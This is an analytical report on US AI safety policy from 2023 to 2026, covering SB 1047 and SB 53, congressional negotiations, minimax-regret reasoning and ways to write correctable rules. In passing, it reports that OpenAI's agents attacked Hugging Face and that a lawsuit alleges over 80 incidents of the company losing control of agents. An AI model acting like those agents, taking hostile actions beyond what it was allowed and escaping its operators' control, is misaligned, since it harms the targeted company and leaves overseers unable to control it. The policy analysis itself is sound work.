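Some people who are themselves concerned about AI have worried that early warnings could discredit later ones. In one scenario, described in 2023, dangerous AI is still more than ten years away. By 2028, AI has brought many benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe. The politicians who spoke up in 2023 look foolish, and people have stopped listening just as the real danger approaches. The suggested remedy was to say openly that nobody knows when the danger will arrive, and that work has to begin now because it takes a long time.

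Critics replied that AI would keep producing impressive and disturbing results, so few people would later see the warnings as a false alarm. A sceptic answered that the public would see AI's benefits every day and rarely experience the feared harms, so politicians would still conclude that the warnings had been wrong.

Tornado warnings offer some evidence that false alarms do harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%. But tornado warnings cover a specific place and time, so residents can easily tell when one was wrong. A warning that AI could become dangerous "within years" is harder to disprove, which may protect the speaker's credibility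 without giving a government much to act on.

So far, the American public has not stopped listening to warnings about AI. Pew Research Center surveys found that 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% wanted safety guardrails for AI. This doesn't refute the 2023 worry, which was about slow progress, because progress has been fast. Leicht's narrower point about pathogens holds up better. Advocates who tie their case to one danger lose credibility if a different one arrives first.

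### The executive order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

Leicht warned in December 2024 that Biden's executive order was in danger. He thought it had turned AI safety into a partisan issue, which also endangered the US testing institute. Green-Lowe, writing after Trump had revoked the order, thought it was a mistake to bypass Congress for a measure that would have reduced the risk only slightly. Others believed that Republicans opposed the order mainly because it was Biden's and that they would not stay hostile to AI safety.

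The third view looks best in hindsight. Trump set up voluntary testing of frontier models by executive order in June 2026. However, he did so after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed his officials, so we can't tell whether Republican resistance would have faded otherwise. The decline of the US institute, which had no basis in law, also shows a limit to Leicht's advice. He recommended putting such bodies into law, but that requires the kind of vote in Congress that he hoped to postpone.

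### SB 1047 and SB 53

If SB 1047 provoked a backlash, the next bill on the same subject should have done worse as a result. California provides a rough test, because Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills and Newsom decided whether to sign each one.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety protocols before training, ability to shut a model down, risk assessments and safeguards, outside audits | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
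| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Liability | State attorney general could hold developers liable for harm | Penalties of up to $1 million for breaking the bill's own rules |
| Companies covered | Developers of models costing $100 million or more | Full duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Final Assembly vote | 48 in favour | 59 in favour |
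| Opponents | 165 registered companies and organisations | Some trade groups, with less noise |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

The bill's content shrank a great deal. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill* notes that the mandatory "kill switch" was gone. SB 53 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. Its maximum fine for the worst events fell from $10 million in the original draft to $1 million in the final version, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

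But SB 53 drew more support than SB 1047. FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists 59 Assembly votes in favour, eleven more than SB 1047 got. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and referred to the lessons of SB 1047, which it had never formally endorsed. It was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Two industry groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress, still opposed the bill, as *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports. Companies continued to resist more quietly, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

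A weaker bill should attract more votes and fewer opponents, so these figures can't settle the question. Opponents may have forced Wiener to ask for less, which would be backlash, or the first attempt may have helped the second. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Transformer found that their recommendations mostly resembled the policies he had just rejected, except that they hardly discussed legal liability. SB 53 followed those recommendations. Without SB 1047, Newsom probably wouldn't have consulted the experts, and there might have been no SB 53.

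Developments in other states fit the second explanation somewhat better. At the start of 2025, the policy-tracking firm MultiState (2025) expected legislators to copy Colorado's broad AI consumer law, which had passed, rather than California's safety bill, which had failed. But the Colorado-style bills failed, and Colorado delayed its own law. AI safety bills were more successful, although MultiState counted only a dozen, in nine states. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

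There is also evidence for Leicht's view. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the network's donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million. SB 1047 and its successors probably contributed to the launch. But the cryptocurrency industry had just shown in the 2024 elections how well such spending could work, so AI companies might have copied it even without those bills.

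### The vote against a moratorium

Opponents of regulation can also push too early. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Many governors and state attorneys general objected, including Republicans. Senators tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

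Senators agreed less than the 99 votes to remove the moratorium suggest. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. The vote shows that few senators would defend a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them, not that 99 senators wanted strong state rules.

After its defeat, the idea of overriding state AI laws came back in 2026 in a milder form, much as SB 1047 had after its own. The new federal proposals would override fewer state laws and give the public some federal protection in exchange.

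### Congress in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. It would override state laws on AI development, but not on AI use, for three years. Large developers would have to publish how they judge whether a model could kill or injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and could be fined up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups immediately attacked the override. One was already running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.

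Obernolte and his co-sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers the most advanced models and requires risk management, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that month.

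In the Senate, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for AI companies. The commerce secretary might have been able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Semafor's reports show how quickly this opening narrowed:

- On 10 September, senators might introduce a bill within a week (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).
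- A day later, they disagreed again about how far to go (Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).
- On 16 September, the window before the elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).
- On 29 September, the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

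In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem everyone could see and considerable political interest, but no agreed proposal. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and Stan describes a dispute over who should run the safety tests. Timing made this worse, because Cruz had cancelled an earlier committee session to concentrate on child safety, and by September most members were about to go home to campaign.

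Companies also use such moments. When legislators want to act but have no bill of their own, a company with good lawyers can supply one. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill in Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

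### The midterm elections and after

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, taking at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). It is unclear how much AI affected the result. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI did not decide many votes outside some local contests. Both can be true, because the poll asked about data centres as well as AI, and people who would have voted Democratic anyway could still call AI a major factor.

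The industry's political spending achieved little. Gage counts $27.9 million from pro-industry super PACs and $44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules or oppose the big AI companies. Two of the latter groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost, though any who lost in a landslide might have lost without the advertisements. The local votes are clearer evidence of public feeling, since 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. But these measures were about electricity, water and land as well as AI, so they don't show support for testing frontier models.

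Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027. He thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Passing a law that soon is possible but would be fast, since Green-Lowe estimates that even a popular bipartisan bill takes Congress at least six to nine months. Trump can also still veto any bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

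As of early December, Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Newsweek reports that two Democrats and a Republican are forming a House caucus on AI safety, and that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee like the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946.

### What one country's history cannot settle

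Nobody can observe what would have happened if advocates had stayed quiet until 2026. Between SB 1047 and the midterms, AI models became far more capable, agents attacked a real company, and the presidency changed parties. Any of these could have changed the politics of AI more than a failed California bill did. The two sides also predict many of the same events. Both expect organised opposition after 2024 and can explain a better opportunity in 2026.

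Britain followed something closer to Leicht's advice. It started with a testing institute, which survived a change of government but is still only a research organisation. This suggests that building institutions first avoids some of the conflict but does not automatically lead to binding rules. However, Britain has different parties, courts and companies, so it is not a good comparison for the United States.

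The American record counts against the strongest form of each position. A failed bill did not ruin the chances of later ones, since three states passed frontier laws within about two years. Opposition also changed over time. Anthropic moved from qualified approval of SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53, and the main opponents became quieter as the demands shrank. The value of b in the formula was probably small for SB 1047, but it may have been larger for the executive order, which the next president could revoke on his own.

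### Judging a window and preparing for it

Headlines about public alarm are a poor guide to whether a law can pass. The September talks suggest some better signs.

| Window opening | Window closing |
|---|---|
| Negotiators publish a text with sponsors from both parties | They return to arguing about basic questions, such as who runs the tests |
| A committee chair sets a date to amend and vote on the bill | The chair cancels or postpones that session |
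| Opponents ask for amendments or offer their own draft | Opponents expect to run out the clock |
| Leaders of the chamber join the talks | An election or recess is weeks away |
| The president's staff say what he would sign | A small measure passes and members feel they have dealt with the issue |

None of these signs is reliable alone. The Senate majority leader had joined the September talks, and they stalled anyway.

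Political windows can close within weeks, so there is a strong case for drafting legislation beforehand. The US drug law of 1962 passed within three months of the thalidomide story because a bill was already in Congress. Sponsors from both parties should agree to the draft in advance, and the agency that would enforce it should confirm that it can. It also helps to prepare a smaller version, because negotiators may get only part of what they want and will make better cuts if they have already considered them.

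A ready draft can also be a bad one. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The act included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years, and many members had little time to read it. Publishing a draft early gives critics time to find its faults before an emergency, but it also gives opponents time to organise, as Leicht warns. For a serious bill, early publication is usually still worth it, because companies with hundreds of lobbyists will organise quickly anyway, while outside experts and the public need longer.

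## Choosing measures that are worth taking under any forecast

Legislators who draft a bill in advance often have to decide what to put in it without knowing whether dangerous capabilities are one year away or ten. They can start with low-regret measures, which impose little burden if the capabilities arrive late and help a lot if they arrive early. Whether a measure is low-regret depends on numbers that people can dispute.

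### Regret and the minimax-regret rule

Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for the situation that actually arises. Under the minimax-regret rule, policymakers choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. They have to list the possible situations but don't need to assign them probabilities.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax-regret rule in 1951. He called the main alternative, minimising the worst possible cost, "ultra-pessimistic" (Manski, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*). Climate economists use Savage's rule because climate models disagree and nobody knows which to trust. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad combined six climate models with seven discount rates to get 42 possible situations. They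 compared 43 policies, which were the best one for each situation plus doing nothing. Under most of their assumptions about costs and damage, the rule picked a policy that kept warming below 2°C.

In a hypothetical example, a government can pass full AI rules, wait, or require reporting while it builds up testing. The downsides of each option include the burden it imposes and any harm it fails to prevent.

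| Policy | Cost if early | Cost if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rules | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Waiting | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Reporting and testing | 45 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |

Reporting and testing has the lowest maximum regret, although it is never the lowest-cost policy. A government that wanted to minimise its worst possible cost would instead choose full rules, which cost at most 40, while reporting and testing can cost 45.

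Expected cost also accounts for the probability of early arrival, p. On average, full rules cost 40 − 20p, waiting costs 100p, and reporting and testing costs 5 + 40p. Reporting and testing has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 0.08 and 0.58. Waiting has the lowest below that range, and full rules have the lowest above it. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If "early" means before 2028, reporting and testing has the lowest expected cost across most of the forecast's range, but full rules do at the top of it.

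The minimax-regret rule can lead to a poor choice when one situation is very unlikely. If the chance of early arrival were 2%, the expected cost would be 2 for waiting and 5.8 for reporting and testing, but a government following the rule would still choose reporting and testing. A government that trusts its forecast should therefore choose the measure with the lowest expected cost. The minimax-regret rule is more useful when forecasts move by years within a few months, as they did in 2026.

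Manski also mentions the statistician Herman Chernoff's objection that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options the rule selects. Suppose someone adds a total ban that costs 0 if the danger comes early and 100 if it comes late. The maximum regret of reporting and testing rises to 45, because the ban would have cost 45 less in the early case. The maximum regret of full rules stays at 40, which is now the lowest. Anyone who uses the rule should check which options are on the list and who put them there.

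Whether a measure is low-regret depends just as much on the costs themselves. If reporting and testing prevented less harm and therefore cost 65 in the early case instead of 45, their maximum regret would be 45 and full rules would be the better choice. The two options have equal maximum regret when that cost is 60. A cheap measure that achieves very little is therefore not low-regret, because the government would regret not having done more.

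### People who disagree about AI propose similar lists

In *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) listed several "no regret" actions that he thought would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. They included outside testing of AI models, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. But he thought these would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. In that case, he thought governments might need steps that they would regret if AI came late, such as mandatory testing before release or security so strict that it made researchers' working lives miserable.

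Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, also favours "robust" interventions that people are unlikely to regret, according to the summary of his interview with Wiblin. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives SB 53 qualified approval. It supports the law's choice of disclosure over rigid technical requirements and says the resulting reports should help legislators write better laws later.

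This agreement is limited because Clark's list includes chip factories and power plants, which would probably speed up AI development. Someone who fears the early arrival of AI capabilities could deeply regret that investment, so a measure can be low-regret for one person and not for another.

### Eight measures compared

The ratings below are judgements. "Dependence" means how far a measure relies on AI continuing to work roughly as it does now.

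| Measure | Cost | Lead time | Ease of reversal | Dependence on current technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices | Low for large developers | About a year by state law | Easy | Low, except in deciding whom to cover |
| Incident reporting | Low | About a year by state law | Easy | Low if the definition of an incident is broad |
| Whistleblower protection | Very low | About a year by state law | Easy | Very low |
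| Government testing capacity | Tens of millions of dollars a year | About a year to first results | Easy, perhaps too easy | High for the tests, low for the staff |
| Technical standards | Mostly experts' time | About three years | Harder once laws rely on them | High for test methods |
| Research on verification | Modest research budgets | A few years | Easy | Moderate, since it assumes large data centres |
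| Security of model weights | Moderate to very high | Months to years | Partial, since companies can't recover the spending | Low |
| Expert hiring | Salaries | Months per person | Easy | Very low |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, offers some evidence on disclosure. Large developers must publish a yearly framework for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a report on a new model before deploying it, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Disclosure probably adds little burden for the leading companies, because they were already publishing similar documents voluntarily, as Winter and Bullock point out. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn those voluntary commitments into public accountability.

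The law's weakness is that hardly anyone checks what the companies write. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes it for leaving enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but so far it relies much more on trust than on verification. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, calls SB 53 a critical first step and says that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

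California's incident reporting law, SB 53, has already done badly in a serious test. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or sooner if people are in imminent danger. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which should make companies less afraid to give details. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under SB 53, losing control of a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured.

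The state learned more by other means. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the attack, and the lawsuit that followed alleges more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of agents. A threshold that excludes near misses defeats much of the purpose of early reporting, which is to learn from small failures before a large one happens. A broader definition would produce more paperwork, but the state could probably manage it because there are so few frontier developers.

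California at least moved quickly to fix the problem. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, his office released what it called the next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

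Whistleblower protection is the least burdensome of these measures, because a company that doesn't retaliate has to do almost nothing to comply. It could still lead to some frivolous lawsuits, and Winter and Bullock add that an overly broad law might help employees leave with trade secrets. The protection doesn't depend on how AI works, since employees can report dangers that legislators didn't foresee.

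SB 53's whistleblower protections for catastrophic risk cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address that risk. Late amendments narrowed them, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous act may be legal. For example, Winter and Bullock think Anthropic would probably have broken no law by releasing Mythos Preview, a highly capable hacking model, to the public without warning. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers even if nobody has broken the law.

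Government testing capacity costs more, but the amounts are small for a national government. Individual tests go out of date fast, while trained staff, secure computers and working relationships with developers stay useful when the technology changes. The American institute's decline shows that a testing body may be too easy to dismantle, so a government that wants one to last should give it a legal basis and a budget.

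Technical standards are the measure least certain to be worth taking under any forecast. They take a long time to develop, which is a reason to start early, as the EU's late standards for high-risk AI show, but an early standard can favour the wrong design. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) give the example of nuclear power in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. Engineers were studying dozens of reactor types in the 1950s, but by 1962 the American regulator accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors became dominant worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. Standards for how a company manages risk, or how testers report their methods, are safer to write early than standards for how to build a model.

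Research on verifying compliance with AI treaties is a good candidate because the tools take a long time to develop. Governments that want a treaty before the tools exist may have to settle for a crude one, whereas if no government ever wants a treaty, only a modest research budget is lost. Some verification methods assume that frontier training needs many chips in large data centres, so a research programme should not rely on those methods alone.

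Security of model weights deserves early attention because a company can't undo the theft of its weights by a foreign government. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary standards, which the US government could make a condition of its grants and contracts, as the Defense Department already does for cybersecurity. This is probably low-regret, but Clark's strictest version is not, because it would slow research and might lead companies to relax their security again after a few years. Better security doesn't help with models whose developers publish the weights.

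Hiring experts is useful under almost any forecast, since every other measure needs people who understand AI. Because government pay is so far below industry's, Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. This would cost less than employing them all permanently, but it would create conflicts of interest, because many of them would work for the companies involved in the emergency.

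### Fifteen goals for producing evidence

Casper and colleagues offer a longer list, with 15 goals that would produce evidence about AI without assuming that any particular risk is real. They also checked how far six countries and the EU had met these goals by February 2025.

| Goal | Fully met by |
|---|---|
| 1. A public institute that studies AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US |
| 2. Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea |
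| 3. Documents on a model's intended uses, behaviour and scale | EU |
| 4. Internal risk assessments | Brazil, EU, South Korea |
| 5. Independent risk assessments | None |
| 6. Published plans to reduce risks to society | EU |
| 7. Monitoring reports after release | EU |
| 8. Documents on security measures | EU |
| 9. Documents on computing resources | None |
| 10. Documents on shutdown procedures | Brazil |
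| 11. Access to these documents for the public (redacted) and regulators (in full) | None |
| 12. Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its peers' | None |
| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | China |
| 14. Whistleblower protection | China, EU |
| 15. Incident reporting | Brazil, EU |

The EU had fully met nine goals; Brazil, China and South Korea had each met three; and Canada, the UK and the US had each met one. Together they had fully met 21 out of a possible 105, and partly met many of the others. Goals 11 and 12 are meant to stop companies from treating the paperwork as a formality, and none of the seven had fully met either.

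The scores assess laws as written, whether or not they are in force. Most of the EU's duties did not yet apply, and Brazil's score rests on a bill that had passed only its Senate. The American score predates SB 53, which now at least partly meets several of the goals for developers in California. Counting goals also treats them as equally valuable, and it can credit a weak incident-reporting law like California's even if that law fails to capture the most important incident.

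### The case against small measures

Reporting rules can burden small firms more than large ones. A hypothetical report that costs $200,000 to prepare would take 0.02% of revenue at a company earning $1 billion and 4% at one earning $5 million. Casper and his co-authors reply that leading developers have already promised to do most of what the 15 goals require. That answers the objection for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but not for a start-up that has promised nothing. Exempting small firms from the heavier duties, as SB 53 does with its yearly framework, would protect them better. Legislators should also agree on common forms, because New York and Illinois have passed similar laws and a small developer could otherwise have to describe one incident in three different ways.

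Disclosure can also substitute for action. Politicians can claim to have dealt with AI, companies can publish documents that nobody reads, and the public may relax. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". In the worked example, this effect would increase the loss from reporting and testing in the early case. If that loss rose above 60, reporting and testing would no longer be the minimax-regret choice. California's experience is mildly reassuring, since the state sought stronger rules within a year of the law taking effect. But it did so after a widely reported attack, so SB 53 may have had little to do with it. Legislators can reduce the risk by specifying in the law which office must read the reports and when it must recommend further action.

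Another worry is that early measures will lead to excessive government power. *GPT2, Five Years On* quotes Clark's description of policy as "a ratchet", meaning that governments rarely give power back. Winter and Bullock accept that a government with more capacity to regulate might use it unwisely, or even against its political enemies, so they leave broader emergency powers off their list. A related fear is that reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and his co-authors reply that legislators who tighten the law because of what they learn have been persuaded by the evidence. This is a good defence of reporting, but it doesn't show that legislators will interpret the evidence well.

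Anton Leicht objects on political grounds. In July 2025, the day after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, he argued in *A Moving Target* that small requests seem inconsistent with claims of vast danger. He thought politicians who want to lead on an issue need a solution to campaign on, so they have little reason to champion the cause if they hear that AI is the riskiest technology ever and that the answer is a reporting requirement. He still supported transparency rules, whistleblower protection and stronger government capacity as clear improvements, but doubted that measures independent of the technology could ever solve the largest problems.

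Leicht is probably right that modest measures make a dull campaign. But SB 53 won more votes than its stricter predecessor, so a modest measure can pass without much enthusiasm. Leicht also concedes that some supporters will prefer the least ambitious proposal. Advocates can also point to the ordinary benefits of these measures. Ball argues that many steps that reduce catastrophic risk also make products more reliable and help with present harms, such as suicides among teenagers who use chatbots. A legislator who accepts that argument can vote for incident reporting without expecting a catastrophe.

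That defence is weaker for an advocate who expects dangerous AI within a year or two. By Clark's reasoning, low-regret measures would not be enough, and presenting them as a full answer would mislead legislators. Such an advocate should ask for low-regret measures as a first step and also argue openly for more burdensome ones, including mandatory testing before release, while admitting that these would look like a mistake if such AI came late.

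## Writing early rules so that they can be corrected

An early rule does less harm if its drafters provide a way to fix the parts that turn out to be wrong. *An Options Approach to Agency Rulemaking* (2013), by the legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, applies option value to this problem. A rule that an agency can later revise or withdraw is worth more than an identical permanent one.

Suppose a rule lasts ten years and has a 40% chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 60% chance of doing 8 units of harm a year. If it can't be repealed early, it does 8 units of net harm on average. If the government learns after two years whether the rule is harmful, and repeals it if so, the average becomes a net gain of 30.4 units. But if legislators repeal a harmful rule only half the time, the gain falls to 11.2. Most of the techniques below are meant to make correction more likely.

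### Sunset clauses

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that the only formal difference between a law with a sunset clause and a permanent one is that the former ends unless the legislature renews it. This default matters a great deal because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. He thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, where the first judgement is likely to be wrong. By the time of the renewal vote, legislators know more, and any panic that produced the law has had time to fade.

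Sunset laws have a mixed record. From 1976, about half the American states passed general sunset laws that required periodic reviews of their agencies. These soon fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. Gersen quotes the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought that only trivial regulations had disappeared, and that legislators would probably have repealed those anyway. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by Jones and Quandt, is more favourable. It finds the most consistent gains where the clauses apply to agencies, and concludes that sunsets work when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is a real choice. *Lasting legislation* (Kysar, 2011) rejects much of the case for sunsets, arguing that they lack the benefits their supporters describe and damage the political process.

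Good laws can also lapse by accident. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that protected American chemical plants from terrorists. One senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired that week. In the example above, a sunset that always removes a harmful rule is better than a 50% chance of repeal, provided legislators let a good rule lapse less than 60% of the time. That condition is easy to meet, but the example assumes that a rule's value stays the same from year to year, and a duty to test AI models could lapse just before it was most needed. It would be safer to put the expiry date on the part most likely to go out of date, such as a numerical threshold, and make the duty itself permanent.

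### Scheduled reviews and planned adaptation

A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force meanwhile. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen described a more demanding version in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010). Under planned adaptation, a government commits in advance both to revising a rule and to producing the knowledge needed for the revision. They looked for this in American environmental, health and safety regulation and found few full examples.

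The US national limits on air pollution are one of the best examples of rules written so that they can be corrected. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review them every five years with advice from independent scientists. When the agency first limited fine particles in 1997, critics doubted the health studies it had relied on. The government paid for more research, and an independent institute reanalysed the main studies and largely confirmed them. The EPA tightened the annual limit in 2012 and again in 2024. But it has often missed the five-year deadline, and it set the 1997 limits only after a health charity sued. A review date therefore works better if outsiders can go to court when the agency ignores it.

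Singer and colleagues describe California's SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, which is one half of planned adaptation. The law's provisions for the other half, revision, are weaker. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The Legislature can ignore the recommendations. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic published figures directly relevant to the main definition.

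### Powers delegated to an agency

Legislators can write the purpose of a rule into law and let an agency set the numbers. California's *SB 1047* would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. In the version covered by a later Assembly analysis, the attorney general no longer had that power, and the technology department would only give advice on the definition.

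Legislatures have reason to keep such decisions themselves, because the definition determines which companies the state can fine and an agency may be easier to lobby out of public view. An agency may also fail to use its power to revise a rule. NIH relaxed its gene-splicing guidelines within three years, but the FAA left its supersonic ban in place for decades. A law that delegates power should also set a deadline for using it and let outsiders petition for a change.

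In November 2026, the Governor of California published recommendations that would delegate much more. The state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies, and it could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. The statute would need to limit such a broad power, for example by specifying what evidence justifies a cap and when the cap expires.

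### Staged start dates and regulatory experiments

A staged start date gives companies and regulators time to prepare. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, a new California law creates a registry of AI auditors that need not be fully operating until January 2029. That seemed a reasonable amount of time to build a new profession, but it looks slow compared with forecasts that highly capable AI will arrive in 2027 or 2028. Governor Newsom has told agencies to speed up the work.

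A rule's start date can also arrive before the preparations are finished, as happened with the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, and legislators then tend to postpone everything. Drafters can reduce this risk by including a simpler duty that starts automatically if the detailed standards are late. For example, the law could require a company to publish its own test methods until official ones exist.

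In a regulatory experiment, a government tries a rule, or an exemption from one, on a limited scale. The best-known kind is the sandbox, in which a regulator lets selected companies test a product under supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and researchers at the Bank for International Settlements later found that companies that entered raised about 15% more capital. This finding shows that the sandbox helped companies find investors, but it doesn't show whether the sandbox led to better rules.

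American states run a looser experiment by passing different laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest AI bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. These experiments will therefore produce little evidence about strict rules. Their results are also hard to interpret, because the same few frontier developers operate in every state and will usually adopt one policy nationwide. Experiments work much better for AI in hiring or medicine, where there are many users to compare and most mistakes can be corrected.

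### Why American laws use 10^26 operations

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains the appeal of compute thresholds, which are based on the number of operations used to train a model. More training computation tends to make models more capable, so a threshold can serve as a first filter for models that might be dangerous. Outsiders can also measure training computation by tracking the chips.

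The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which didn't explain it. The likely reason is that no known model had yet used that much computing power. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold would exclude every existing model and cover the next generation. The order told the commerce secretary to define better conditions and keep them up to date, and 10^26 applied only until then. President Trump revoked the order before that happened, but by then California's legislators had used the figure in SB 1047. They used it again in SB 53, and New York adopted it too. Using the same figure meant that companies would not have to apply a different test in each jurisdiction.

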